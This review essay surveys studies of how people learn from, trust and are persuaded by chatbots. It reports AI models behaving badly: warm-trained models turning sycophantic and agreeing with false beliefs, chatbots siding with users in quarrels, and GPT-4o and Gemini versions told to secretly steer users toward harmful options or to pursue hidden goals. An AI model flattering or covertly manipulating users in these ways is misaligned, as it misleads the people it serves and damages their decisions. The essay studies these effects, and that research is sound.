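Researchers can test the effect of seeming human more cleanly by keeping the words the same and changing who people think is speaking. In *The impact of perceived human and computer interaction on collaborative learning*, Crompton, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) did this with 24 people aged 66 to 79. Each person drew two routes on maps by following spoken directions. The directions for one route supposedly came from "Rosie", a research assistant in the next room, and those for the other from a computer. But the same system gave both sets of directions, and a hidden experimenter chose its responses.

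People spent about as long on each map and spoke about as often to each partner. But when they redrew the routes from memory, they scored about 3 points higher out of 36 on the route they had learned from Rosie. The gap was similar immediately afterwards, an hour later and a week later. For comparison, forgetting lowered their scores by nearly 10 points over the week. They also rated the computer's directions as worse, although the content was identical.

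This is the clearest sign that adults may retain more from a source they think is human. However, Rosie had a natural voice and the computer had a synthetic one, which alone might explain the difference, even though participants found both easy to understand. The same might be true of Mayer's early experiment. Crompton and colleagues couldn't run the study with younger adults because none of those in the pilot believed Rosie was real.

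Studies of written feedback, where no voice distinguishes the sources, provide less support for the idea that adults learn more from an AI that seems human. Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026), in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, describe a 2009 experiment in which Anastasiya Lipnevich and Jeffrey Smith told students that detailed comments on their essays came from either an instructor or a computer. The label had little effect on how well the students did. In a follow-up, some students who thought their feedback came from a computer discounted its praise because they assumed it praised everybody. Vu and colleagues also cite a 2026 meta-analysis by Kaliisa and others, which found no significant overall difference in learning between AI and human feedback, though results varied widely.

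Vu and colleagues had 27 programming students chat with two tutors, one labelled human and the other AI, both played by the same person. Students often doubted that an AI could care about them, but saw few consistent differences in the quality of the teaching. Some worked harder for the tutor labelled human, while others were more anxious about making mistakes in front of it. If both reactions are common, they could cancel out in an average. The researchers did not test what the students had learned.

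A label can also shift people's opinion of feedback one way and their agreement with it the other. In *Students' psychological biases towards teacher and AI-generated feedback* (2026), language learners tended to rate identical feedback more highly when they thought it came from a teacher, but they made more revisions when they thought it came from an AI. Making a revision shows that a student accepted the correction, but not that the student learned to avoid the same mistake in the next essay.

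### Learning the mistakes too

The lessons discussed so far were meant to be accurate. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, planted factual errors in a chatbot that taught introductory statistics to 177 college students and other adults. Participants could consult a textbook and search the web, and they earned a small bonus for reporting a problem. Even so, they had about a 15% chance of correctly reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Participants who encountered errors got 25–30% of the related practice problems right, compared with 60–66% for those who didn't.

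People who trusted the chatbot less reported more of its errors. Some checked an answer only when it conflicted with what they already knew, which is little help to a beginner. But the researchers did not ask whether participants thought the chatbot had a mind, so the trust may have come from its fluent, confident answers alone. The study was only partly randomised, and some people may have noticed an error without reporting it.

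Errors don't always prevent learning. In *When LLMs Hallucinate* (2025), Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues studied the effect of wrong AI feedback on twelve mathematics problems. In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (2026), Nagashima, Hladký and Rief cite that study as evidence that even very inaccurate feedback can support learning under some conditions. They also cite research in which students understood algebra better after correcting wrong solutions than after studying only right ones. Students may learn from a tutor's mistake if they notice it, but may accept it as correct if they don't.

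Social agency theory makes no clear prediction about whether learners will notice errors. A learner who works harder to make sense of a lesson should be more likely to notice when it doesn't make sense, but one who expects a cooperative partner may look for a way to make a false statement fit.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have measured mind attribution, learning and acceptance of a planted error together. In *Physical embodiment and anthropomorphism of AI tutors* (2025), 56 students rated how sociable, alive and agent-like their AI tutors seemed, and those who found them more sociable performed worse on the task. Sociable tutors may be distracting, or struggling students may pay more attention to the tutor's manner. The researchers did not plant errors to see who would accept them.

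A better experiment could give adults a lesson on an unfamiliar subject, such as how kidneys work, from a chatbot whose replies are fixed in advance. Four of the lesson's 20 statements would be false, and the false ones would vary between participants. Half the participants would first hear that the chatbot wants to help them understand, and half would hear how it generates text. The researchers could vary the chatbot's appearance separately, as in *Effectiveness of Humanized AI Avatars and Messenger Gender for Dental Postprocedure Instructions*. In that study, a real person, a lifelike avatar or a cartoon avatar delivered the same script, and only some viewers learned that an avatar was AI-generated.

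During the lesson, participants would mark each statement as true or false. They would then rate the chatbot's intelligence, its feelings and whether it wanted to inform them. A week later, without the chatbot, they would answer questions about the true and false statements and solve new problems. Another group would have no lesson, to measure how many people held the same false beliefs without it.

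If seeing the chatbot as a willing teacher only makes people more agreeable, they will accept more errors during the lesson but know no more a week later. If it makes them absorb everything more deeply, they will remember more of the truths and more of the errors. If they remember more truths but fewer errors, the extra effort will have improved their judgement.

The experiment would need roughly 390 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20, about the size found for on-screen characters. Researchers would also have to make sure that people notice the description. *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* (König, Podszun and colleagues, 2026) found that only 41.5% of readers noticed a note under a text saying that ChatGPT had written it. At that rate, if a description affects only the people who notice it, an effect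 of 0.20 among them averages about 0.08 across the whole group, and the experiment would need about 2,300 people per group to detect it.

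## Does feeling understood by an AI make people accept its errors?

If Fonagy is right, people who feel understood become more willing to believe what they hear next, including things that are false. For this to explain over-trust in chatbots, people must feel understood by something they know is a machine, and the feeling must lead them to accept claims they would otherwise reject. Researchers have studied the feeling much more than its effect on belief.

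### Feeling heard by a machine

In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked people to describe a complex situation they were dealing with, then gave each of them a reply written by a person or an AI, sometimes with a false label naming the author. AI-written replies made people feel more heard, but people felt less heard when they thought a reply came from an AI. The two effects roughly cancelled out. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025), people who saw truthful labels felt equally heard by humans and AI.

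In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants imagined distressing events, such as visiting their father and finding that he had died in his sleep. Each time, they chose a card from one of two truthfully labelled decks, "HUMAN" or "AI", and read a reply from that source. They chose the human deck 57% of the time in the first study and 58% in the second. But in the second study, they felt more comforted, cared for and validated by the AI's replies, by 0.84 points on a seven-point scale.

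Part of that lead came from weak competition, because five undergraduates had written all the human replies, 40 each. In a third study, the human replies came from trained crisis responders and members of the public whose replies other people had rated as highly empathetic. The AI's lead shrank to 0.21 points, and people chose the human deck 62% of the time.

Participants in the second study rated the AI's replies as more effortful than the human replies, by 0.78 points on a five-point scale, although Yirmiya and Fonagy expected effort to remain a human advantage. The more effort participants saw in a reply, the more heard they felt. They may have been judging how careful the text seemed rather than how much work went into it.

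People can feel understood by a chatbot without believing that it cares about them. Users interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) doubted that chatbots could care, but felt understood when a chatbot remembered relevant details or recognised feelings they hadn't mentioned. In Fonagy's account, a therapist also makes a patient feel understood by naming an unspoken feeling.

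People might like support from an AI for reasons other than feeling understood, such as relief or pleasant surprise. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) ran six studies with 3,341 American adults on support after small upsets such as a rude remark. People worried less about being judged when the support came from an AI, and felt better as a result. They also expected little empathy from an AI and got more than they expected, though this surprise should fade as people get used to chatbots.

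These studies measured how replies made people feel, not whether people believed them. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* comes a little closer to measuring belief because readers also rated reliability. When they thought an AI had written the medical advice, they rated it as less empathetic and less reliable by almost the same amount (both a little over a quarter of a standard deviation). Fonagy's theory would predict that the two ratings fall together, but the AI label could also have lowered each one separately. One participant in *SENSE-7* (2025), a study of empathy in longer conversations, said that "answering a question incorrectly but with emotion isn't helpful". Most people would judge an answer this way only if they noticed that it was incorrect.

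### Warmer models, more mistakes

Feeling understood is a riskier reason to trust a chatbot if the chatbots that produce this feeling are less accurate than others. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found that they may be, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*). The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then trained five language models on the warmer replies and compared each with its original version on questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

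The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. The table shows how much higher the warm models' error rates were.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
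| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathises and agrees. The article's summary mentions increases of 10 to 30 points, but most of the averages are lower.

Any extra training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models kept their scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except the smallest, which lost nearly nine points on general knowledge.

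Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth is the main cause of lost accuracy. They trained three models on 15,870 conversations, once in a warm style and once with the original wording. On a test of common misconceptions, Llama lost nine points with either version. On trivia, it lost six points with the warm replies and two with the original ones. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the mismatch between long, chatty training conversations and short test questions. Their comparison may be fairer than one between warm and cold models, because training a cold model to be direct and concise could itself improve accuracy, which would exaggerate the harm done by warmth.

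But their own results suggest that constant warmth makes models less honest under pressure. They trained the models again on material that resembled the tests, with replies that were either always warm or warm only where it suited the subject. They then measured honesty by testing whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as true. Llama lost 23 points with constant warmth and 8 with selective warmth, and the other two models also did worse with constant warmth. This fits Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that warm models do especially badly when the user has already stated a false belief.

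Both teams tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so their figures are a poor guide to how often current chatbots make mistakes. Warmth also doesn't have to increase errors. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm about everything, its trivia score fell from 73% to 62%, but the score did not fall when they asked for warmth only on emotional subjects. Where warmth does increase errors, feeling understood is a misleading guide to whom to believe, much as it is when fraudsters use sympathy, although nobody has set out to deceive.

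### Do users believe the warmer chatbot?

Ibrahim and colleagues tested models without human users, so their experiments can't show whether people would believe the extra errors. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) comes closest to testing that. It gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from either a warm or a neutral chatbot. Three of the six answers were wrong. For example, the chatbot might name the mosquito as the single man-eating animal that killed the most people, when the correct answer was a tigress from Champawat. People could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

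People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral one's. Warmth did not change how much they checked the answers, which depended mainly on the person. Some checked every answer, while others never did. Warmth also did not change how many questions people got right overall. This is possible because the questions had several options, so someone who agreed with a wrong answer might otherwise have guessed a different wrong one. Since participants saw the chatbot's answer before giving their own, the experiment can't show how many of them it misled. It also tested a friendly tone on trivia questions, which is very different from feeling understood.

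A warm chatbot could mislead people by making more errors and by getting people to accept a larger share of them. Suppose a neutral chatbot answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. A warm version would get 274 wrong if its error rate were higher by 7.4 percentage points, the average increase Ibrahim and colleagues found. Suppose also that users accept half of the neutral chatbot's errors and 60% of the warm one's (both acceptance rates are invented).

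| | Original model, 200 errors | Warm model, 274 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Users accept 50% of errors | 100 | 137 |
| Users accept 60% of errors | 120 | 164 |

Training alone adds 37 accepted errors and tone alone adds 20, but together they add 64 because the tone also leads users to accept more of the errors that training introduces. An experiment that gives everyone the same answers can't measure the effect of training, and a test of models without users can't measure the effect of tone. Yazan and colleagues cite one study, by Takayanagi and others, that found some of both effects. People in it trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse.

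### Understanding or agreement?

Warmth is easy to confuse with agreement because a sympathetic reply often takes the user's side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They first tested eleven AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

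In the first of three experiments, 804 people imagined being one of these writers and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Half the replies had a warm, humanlike style and half a neutral, machinelike one. On seven-point scales, people who read an endorsement rated themselves about two points more in the right and about one and a half points less willing to apologise or make amends. The style made no significant difference to either judgement.

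In another experiment, 801 people read neutral replies that supposedly came from a person or an AI. They trusted the supposed person more, but an endorsement swayed them about equally under either label. The remaining 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI over eight turns. Those whose AI took their side felt one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to make amends. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were about 13% more inclined to use it again.

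So agreement changed people's judgements, but a warm manner did not. Warm criticism was no more effective than neutral criticism, which is particularly awkward for Fonagy's account, in which therapists make people feel understood so that they can accept unwelcome remarks. However, a friendly style is not the same as an accurate account of how someone feels, and Cheng and colleagues did not measure whether people felt understood. Endorsement may have made them feel understood, but people also like to hear that they are right, which explains the results without assuming that they became more open to learning.

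The experiments fit the machine heuristic better. Endorsement had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, and participants often called an AI "fair" or "honest" when it had only repeated their own view. But the cause could run the other way, because people who have just been told they were right have a motive to think the adviser was impartial.

It is also hard to say how far people were accepting errors. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral reply for comparison, so critical replies may have caused some of the gap by making people doubt themselves. For the imagined quarrels, the forum's verdict is at least a standard to judge by. In the live conversations, nobody knew who had been at fault, so people who felt more in the right were not necessarily mistaken.

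### Who is most exposed?

The effect of endorsement held across demographic groups, personalities and levels of familiarity with AI, so Cheng and colleagues think almost anyone could be susceptible. Fonagy's theory suggests that susceptibility should vary more between people, and Yirmiya and Fonagy worry most about trauma survivors who are both mistrustful and credulous.

In *Predicting Engagement With Conversational Agents in Mental Health Therapy*, Fanny Guglielmucci and Daniela Di Basilio asked 735 students at an Italian university how willing they would be to have psychotherapy from an AI alone. They report that each extra point of epistemic trust in AI multiplied the odds of a more willing answer by 1.75. A student with a 20% chance of being willing would have about a 30% chance with one more point.

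The true figure is probably lower than 1.75, which matches the table for a statistical model that the researchers rejected because the data violated one of its assumptions. The table for their preferred model gives 1.24, which would raise a 20% chance only to 24%. The paper also reports three different confidence intervals for the 1.75, and one of them, 1.10 to 1.41, excludes 1.75 but fits 1.24 well.

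Even the smaller figure partly reflects how the researchers worded the questions. They adapted the epistemic trust questionnaire to AI, so one item became "When I have a personal problem, I usually ask AI for advice", which partly overlaps with the question about AI therapy. The survey also measured students' willingness to use an AI, not whether they believed its mistakes. Credulity would be more relevant to mistakes, but it was only weakly related to willingness in the preferred model, and the relationship had the opposite sign in the rejected one.

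Guglielmucci and Di Basilio cite a 2021 study by Gillath and colleagues in which insecure attachment predicted low trust in AI. Cues that reminded people of secure relationships raised their trust, but cues that only improved their mood did not. This gives Fonagy's theory some support, since it ties trust in AI to the same sense of security as trust in people. However, that security came from the experimenters' cues, not from anything the AI did.

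Insecure people might still come to depend on a chatbot they don't especially trust, because it can't reject them. In the Italian survey, students who were afraid of opening up to professionals were slightly more willing to have therapy from an AI. The article also concludes that people with avoidant attachment styles are more inclined towards AI, but its tables show they were slightly less willing than others.

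People in distress may be more exposed to errors even if they are no more trusting than other users. The warm models' accuracy fell most when users said they were sad, so sad users would have more errors to catch.

### Can a chatbot feed a delusion?

The most serious form of the worry concerns delusions, false beliefs that people hold firmly despite the evidence. In psychiatry, a *folie à deux* is a delusion that two people share and strengthen in each other. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a chatbot can play the second person's part.

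Suppose a man suspects that his coworkers are plotting against him and tells a sycophantic chatbot, which treats his suspicion as reasonable. He takes this as confirmation from a knowledgeable and sympathetic outsider, and returns with a stronger version of the suspicion. The chatbot bases its next reply on the whole conversation, which now contains more evidence for the plot and little against it. If he also withdraws from his friends, he loses the people most likely to disagree with him.

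Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 simulated conversations about not being invited to a team lunch. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia, another played the chatbot, and a third rated each message's paranoia from 1 to 10. More paranoid messages from the user predicted more paranoid replies from the chatbot (a coefficient of 0.45), and the reverse also held (0.37).

If those coefficients are in points on the scale, an extra point of paranoia in the user would add 0.45 points to the chatbot's reply, which would then add about 0.17 points to the user's next message. This back-and-forth effect alone would soon fade. Paranoia would build up only if existing beliefs also persisted on both sides, as they do in people with delusions.

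The simulation is weak evidence about people, as Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge. No human took part, and the researchers had told some of the simulated chatbots to encourage paranoia. The results show that paranoid language in a conversation can lead a language model to produce more of it, but not how a frightened person would respond or how often ordinary chatbots behave this way.

The evidence about people is mainly case reports. Newspapers have described delusions, suicide and attempted murder after long involvement with a chatbot, and two of the article's authors, who work in British mental health clinics, have seen similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis and mania. These reports show that the problem is worth studying, but they can't show what would have happened to the same people without a chatbot.

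Sceptics can reply that people who are already unwell seek out these conversations. Dohnány and colleagues themselves note that people with psychiatric diagnoses are more often isolated and lonely, which leads them to use chatbots for longer and more often. Heavy users would then be in worse health than others even if chatbots did no harm. The same doubt applies to two studies that Dohnány and colleagues cite, from OpenAI and MIT, which linked heavy use with loneliness and emotional dependence, particularly among the most isolated participants.

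Both accounts could be true of the same person, if illness leads someone to a chatbot and the chatbot then makes the illness worse. To find out, researchers would have to measure how firmly people hold a belief before they discuss it with a chatbot, then follow them for months alongside similar people who don't use one. Dohnány and colleagues call much of their proposal speculative. They also suggest that chatbots may come to influence the wider public's beliefs more by seeming impartial and well informed than by being good company.

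## Does AI persuasion depend on seeing the AI as an agent?

If chatbots sway people mainly by seeming impartial and well informed, it should matter little whether users think somebody is addressing them. Persuasion experiments can test this by changing who seems to be speaking. Researchers measure how firmly people believe something before and after an AI argues with them.

### Error, persuasion and manipulation

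Suppose a woman asks a chatbot which of two pension funds to choose. If the chatbot misreads a table and gives her the wrong fee, it has made an error. If it says it favours one fund and gives accurate reasons, it is persuading her honestly. But if a company has told it to promote the more expensive fund, and the chatbot exploits her fear of being poor in old age while leaving out the fees, it is manipulating her, even if every sentence is true.

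In a Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish persuasion from manipulation by how the influence works. Rational persuasion is open about its aim and offers facts and reasons that people can weigh for themselves. Manipulation bypasses their reasoning, for example by misrepresenting information or exploiting a bias. Deception, or deliberately causing a false belief, is one form of manipulation. On this view, an attempt at manipulation wrongs people even if it fails, so Akbulut and colleagues measure attempts and results separately.

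A chatbot can be used to manipulate people without having intentions of its own, because the intention can belong to whoever wrote its instructions. A user who checks the facts may catch errors but still miss manipulation unless she also asks who benefits.

### The same words from a different speaker

If people look for an intention to inform when deciding whether to trust a message, the same words should persuade them more when they come from a person than from an AI. The opposite should happen if people trust machines because they see them as neutral.

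In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read a message in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but the researchers told some readers that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author. Support rose by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale, and the label made no significant difference. Most readers believed the label they were given (95% for the AI label and 89% for the human one). The researchers chose policies on which few people hold firm views, so the label had a good chance of affecting how persuasive the messages were.

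In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested conversations instead of single messages. They had 955 people discuss a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with GPT-4o, which they introduced as either an AI or an "expert". They also varied whether it wrote in a humanlike style. Confidence in the belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for other beliefs. Neither the introduction nor the style made a significant difference to the drop.

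Boissin and colleagues calculate that the data favour a model without these two factors by more than 500,000 to one. This is less decisive than it sounds, because the model with the factors had six extra terms. If the evidence were spread evenly across those terms, it would be about nine to one against each. The test of the label was also weakened because only 45% of the "expert" group clearly described their partner as human, while 21% suspected an AI.

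The main contrary result comes from Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. Their 554 British and American participants had negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine. Those in the two treatment groups discussed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which was introduced as either an AI or a person, such as a journalist in training. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points with the AI label and 13 with the human one. Participants who were told they were talking to an AI rated it as less neutral, and this difference statistically accounted for about two thirds of the gap between the labels. Ballot and colleagues had expected the AI label to be more persuasive because an AI would seem more neutral.

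Two of the researchers' choices may have exaggerated the gap. They excluded 87 people who suspected that their supposedly human partner was an AI, which may have left the most trusting people in that group. They also made the chatbot write like a person under both labels, so its messages were blunter than people expect from an AI. But health may really differ from other topics, since people have more at stake and may look harder at who is advising them.

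Ballot and colleagues also asked participants in the AI group whether the AI had acted intentionally and could have chosen to respond differently. These ratings barely correlated with belief change (r = 0.02). With 185 people, the true correlation could plausibly be between about −0.12 and 0.16, so a strong relationship is unlikely. This is the most direct evidence on agency in any of these experiments, although believing that an AI makes choices differs from believing that it wants to inform you.

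Other label studies have mixed results, partly because they measure different things. In work by Teigen and others, described in the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), people judged arguments less persuasive when an AI had supposedly written them. But people can call an argument weak and still be persuaded by it. In *Artificial Influence?*, 1,690 Americans with false or unsupported beliefs talked to the same chatbot, labelled as ChatGPT, a human expert or a layperson. According to Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, the chatbot's success did not depend on a uniquely credible source, though Boissin and colleagues cite the study as finding that the human expert label persuaded more.

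Most of these experiments used an AI to correct false beliefs, so they show whether people accept good advice. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* is more relevant to over-trust. In two experiments with 1,223 people, a misleading AI-written article influenced readers' reasoning regardless of whether they thought a human or an AI had written it. Lowering their general trust in AI did not significantly reduce the article's influence.

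### What the speaker wants

Telling people about an AI's aims reduces its persuasive effect more than telling them that it is an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no label and another saw a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated. The notice made almost no difference, probably because 98–99% of people in every group realised they were talking to a chatbot. A third group also read the chatbot's instructions, which were to persuade them and to conceal that goal. Their attitudes moved by 6.3 points, compared with about 13 in the other groups.

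In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT tried to correct 2,144 Americans' misconceptions about economics. Warning participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive. Those who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more, so they were still paying attention.

| Study | Sample | What participants learned | Change in persuasion | 95% interval |
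|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | 1,601 | The author is an AI, not a human expert | −1.0 points | −2.9 to 0.8 |
| Gallegos and colleagues | 1,601 | The author is an AI (compared with no label) | +0.1 points | −1.7 to 2.0 |
| Ballot and colleagues | 554 | The speaker is an AI, not a person | −5.9 points | −9.2 to −2.6 |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 1,500 | The speaker is an AI (compared with no label) | +0.1 points | −2.0 to 2.1 (90% interval) |
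| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 1,500 | The AI's aim and instructions (compared with the AI label alone) | −6.8 points | −9.3 to −4.4 |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | 2,144 | The AI is biased against their party | −28% | −40% to −16% |

(Points are on a 100-point scale. Boissin and colleagues' article gives no interval for the effect of their label.)

People evidently consider motives when someone draws attention to them, whether they attribute those motives to the chatbot or to the organisation behind it. This supports the theory of epistemic vigilance more than Fonagy's, because it shows that suspicion makes people less receptive, but not that a sign of goodwill makes them more so. ChatGPT was defending the consensus among economists and had instructions to be truthful, so the warning about bias made people reject good corrections.

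An experiment in *Just the Facts* seems to conflict with these results. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) told some participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory, and found no detectable loss of persuasion (−1.8 points, with an interval from −6.1 to 2.5). But the usual effect in that study was 10.9 points, so a loss of more than half is still within the interval. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants also learned that the chatbot had orders to hide its aim, which is a stronger reason for suspicion than the aim alone.

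### How much depends on the facts

An AI's persuasiveness seems to depend more on what it says than on who appears to be saying it. The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with language models. The researchers told the models to use one of eight approaches, including storytelling, appeals to moral values and deep canvassing, a method based on respectful, sustained conversation. Providing plenty of facts and evidence was the most persuasive approach, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing did worse than that basic instruction.

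Each additional factual claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the versions tested. This is a correlation, and the versions differed in other ways, but the pattern held whether instructions or extra training raised the number of claims.

Personalisation added much less. Giving a model information such as the user's initial opinion and the reasons for it, or training it on such information, raised persuasion by 0.43 points on average (0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. Fonagy's account implies that information about how someone sees an issue should make an AI considerably more persuasive. However, users could also reveal things about themselves to the other models as they talked, and an AI can have information about someone's opinions without making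 them feel understood. Akbulut and colleagues cite a study by Matz and others in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive.

In two experiments with 2,193 Americans, Costello and colleagues changed one feature of the debunking conversation at a time. When they told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by 3.8 points instead of 10.9. Presenting the conversation as a debate, halving the length of the replies or telling the AI to inform rather than persuade made no detectable difference to the fall in belief, even though the AI told only to inform built much less rapport. In the conversations they analysed, a one-standard-deviation increase in factual rebuttal was associated with 4.9 points more belief change (2.3 to 7.3), while the same increase in rapport was associated with a difference of −0.1 points (−2.2 to 1.9).

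Together with the label experiments, this favours an explanation based on content. Removing the facts from the AI's messages takes away most of the effect, while changing only the speaker usually makes little difference. Trust in AI still plays a part. Costello and colleagues found that each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale went with 2.1 points more persuasion, although people with low trust also changed their minds.

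However, facts might persuade because each one gives the listener another reason to agree, or because a long list makes the AI look like an expert. In the second case the listener is judging the speaker, which would fit Colombatto and colleagues' finding that people take more advice from an AI they think is intelligent. But people can think an AI is competent without believing that it wants to teach them.

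The best remaining evidence that signals of teaching make AI more persuasive comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, in which talking to an AI was 41–52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from one. Replies that respond to the listener are an ostensive cue, so they might have made people more receptive, but they also leave room for more facts and for answers to objections. Costello and colleagues found that a single message tailored to the person's own reasons had about 79% of the conversation's effect (58% to 101%), which suggests that much of the benefit comes from addressing those reasons.

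### Persuasive and less accurate

People who respond to facts can still be misled, because they can't check dozens of claims in a nine-minute chat. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall, but the most persuasive versions were less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers also estimated that an AI combining all the most persuasive features would make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, or between six and seven false claims. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate, or about one false claim.

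These models' persuasiveness does not seem to come from their false claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. It was not significantly less persuasive either, so listeners may not have noticed the extra false claims, although accuracy fell by only 2.5 percentage points.

False claims may matter more to persuasion when the conclusion is also false. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that GPT-4o could also talk people into conspiracy theories. Telling it to use only accurate information greatly reduced this ability, as one would expect if people were responding to its evidence. A corrective conversation reversed the new beliefs.

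### An AI that works against the user

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary decisions about purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or about emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to one of three versions of GPT-4o. One was designed to help them, another to secretly steer them towards a harmful option, and the third to do the same with a list of psychological tactics to draw on.

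For purchases, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the plain manipulative version, 59.6% with the version that had the tactics and 28.3% with the helpful one. The abstract gives 62.3% for the plain version and 35.8% for the helpful one, but the gap is large either way. For emotional problems, the figures were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%. The helpful version also led far more people to switch to the best option. Participants were apparently willing to follow the AI towards both good and bad choices, though they might have been more careful with their own money. The products also had no brand names, so people had little besides a description and the AI's advice to judge them by.

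Most participants, between 76% and 87% depending on the group, thought the manipulative versions were helpful. Apparent goodwill could have made them less wary, or the advice could simply have sounded sensible. Giving the AI a list of tactics did not increase harm, even though it mostly chose tactics that make people feel good. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rapport, because the version without the list was also told to consider users' emotions and could be charming too. In the purchase decisions, 13% of participants who used the version without the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 29% of those who used the version with it. Using more tactics may have made the AI's aim easier to notice.

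Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health. Some versions of the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques, while others had only the hidden goal. The model could change people's beliefs and behaviour, but using manipulative techniques more often did not consistently make it more successful. Results also varied by topic and country. The measure of success includes people persuaded by ordinary arguments, so it can't show how many people the model manipulated.

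These findings suggest that an AI can steer people badly without seeming caring, perhaps just by choosing which facts to mention. How it presents a choice still matters a great deal. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), the share of people who chose a sponsored book ranged from 22.4% to 61.1% across five conditions, when random choice would give 20%. This shows influence but not necessarily harm, since a sponsored book may be a good one.

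### What a label or a short chat can miss

Labeling a speaker as human or AI changes what people know about it, but may not change their impression of it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with an AI that took their side. A notice that it was an AI didn't change their impressions of it. Stronger warnings about sycophancy made it seem less objective, but people felt just as understood and cared for. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that some participants disagreed with a label or reinterpreted it because the writing didn't sound like what they expected from a human or an AI. Experiments in which the label makes no difference to persuasion therefore can't rule out that people's impression of the speaker affects it.

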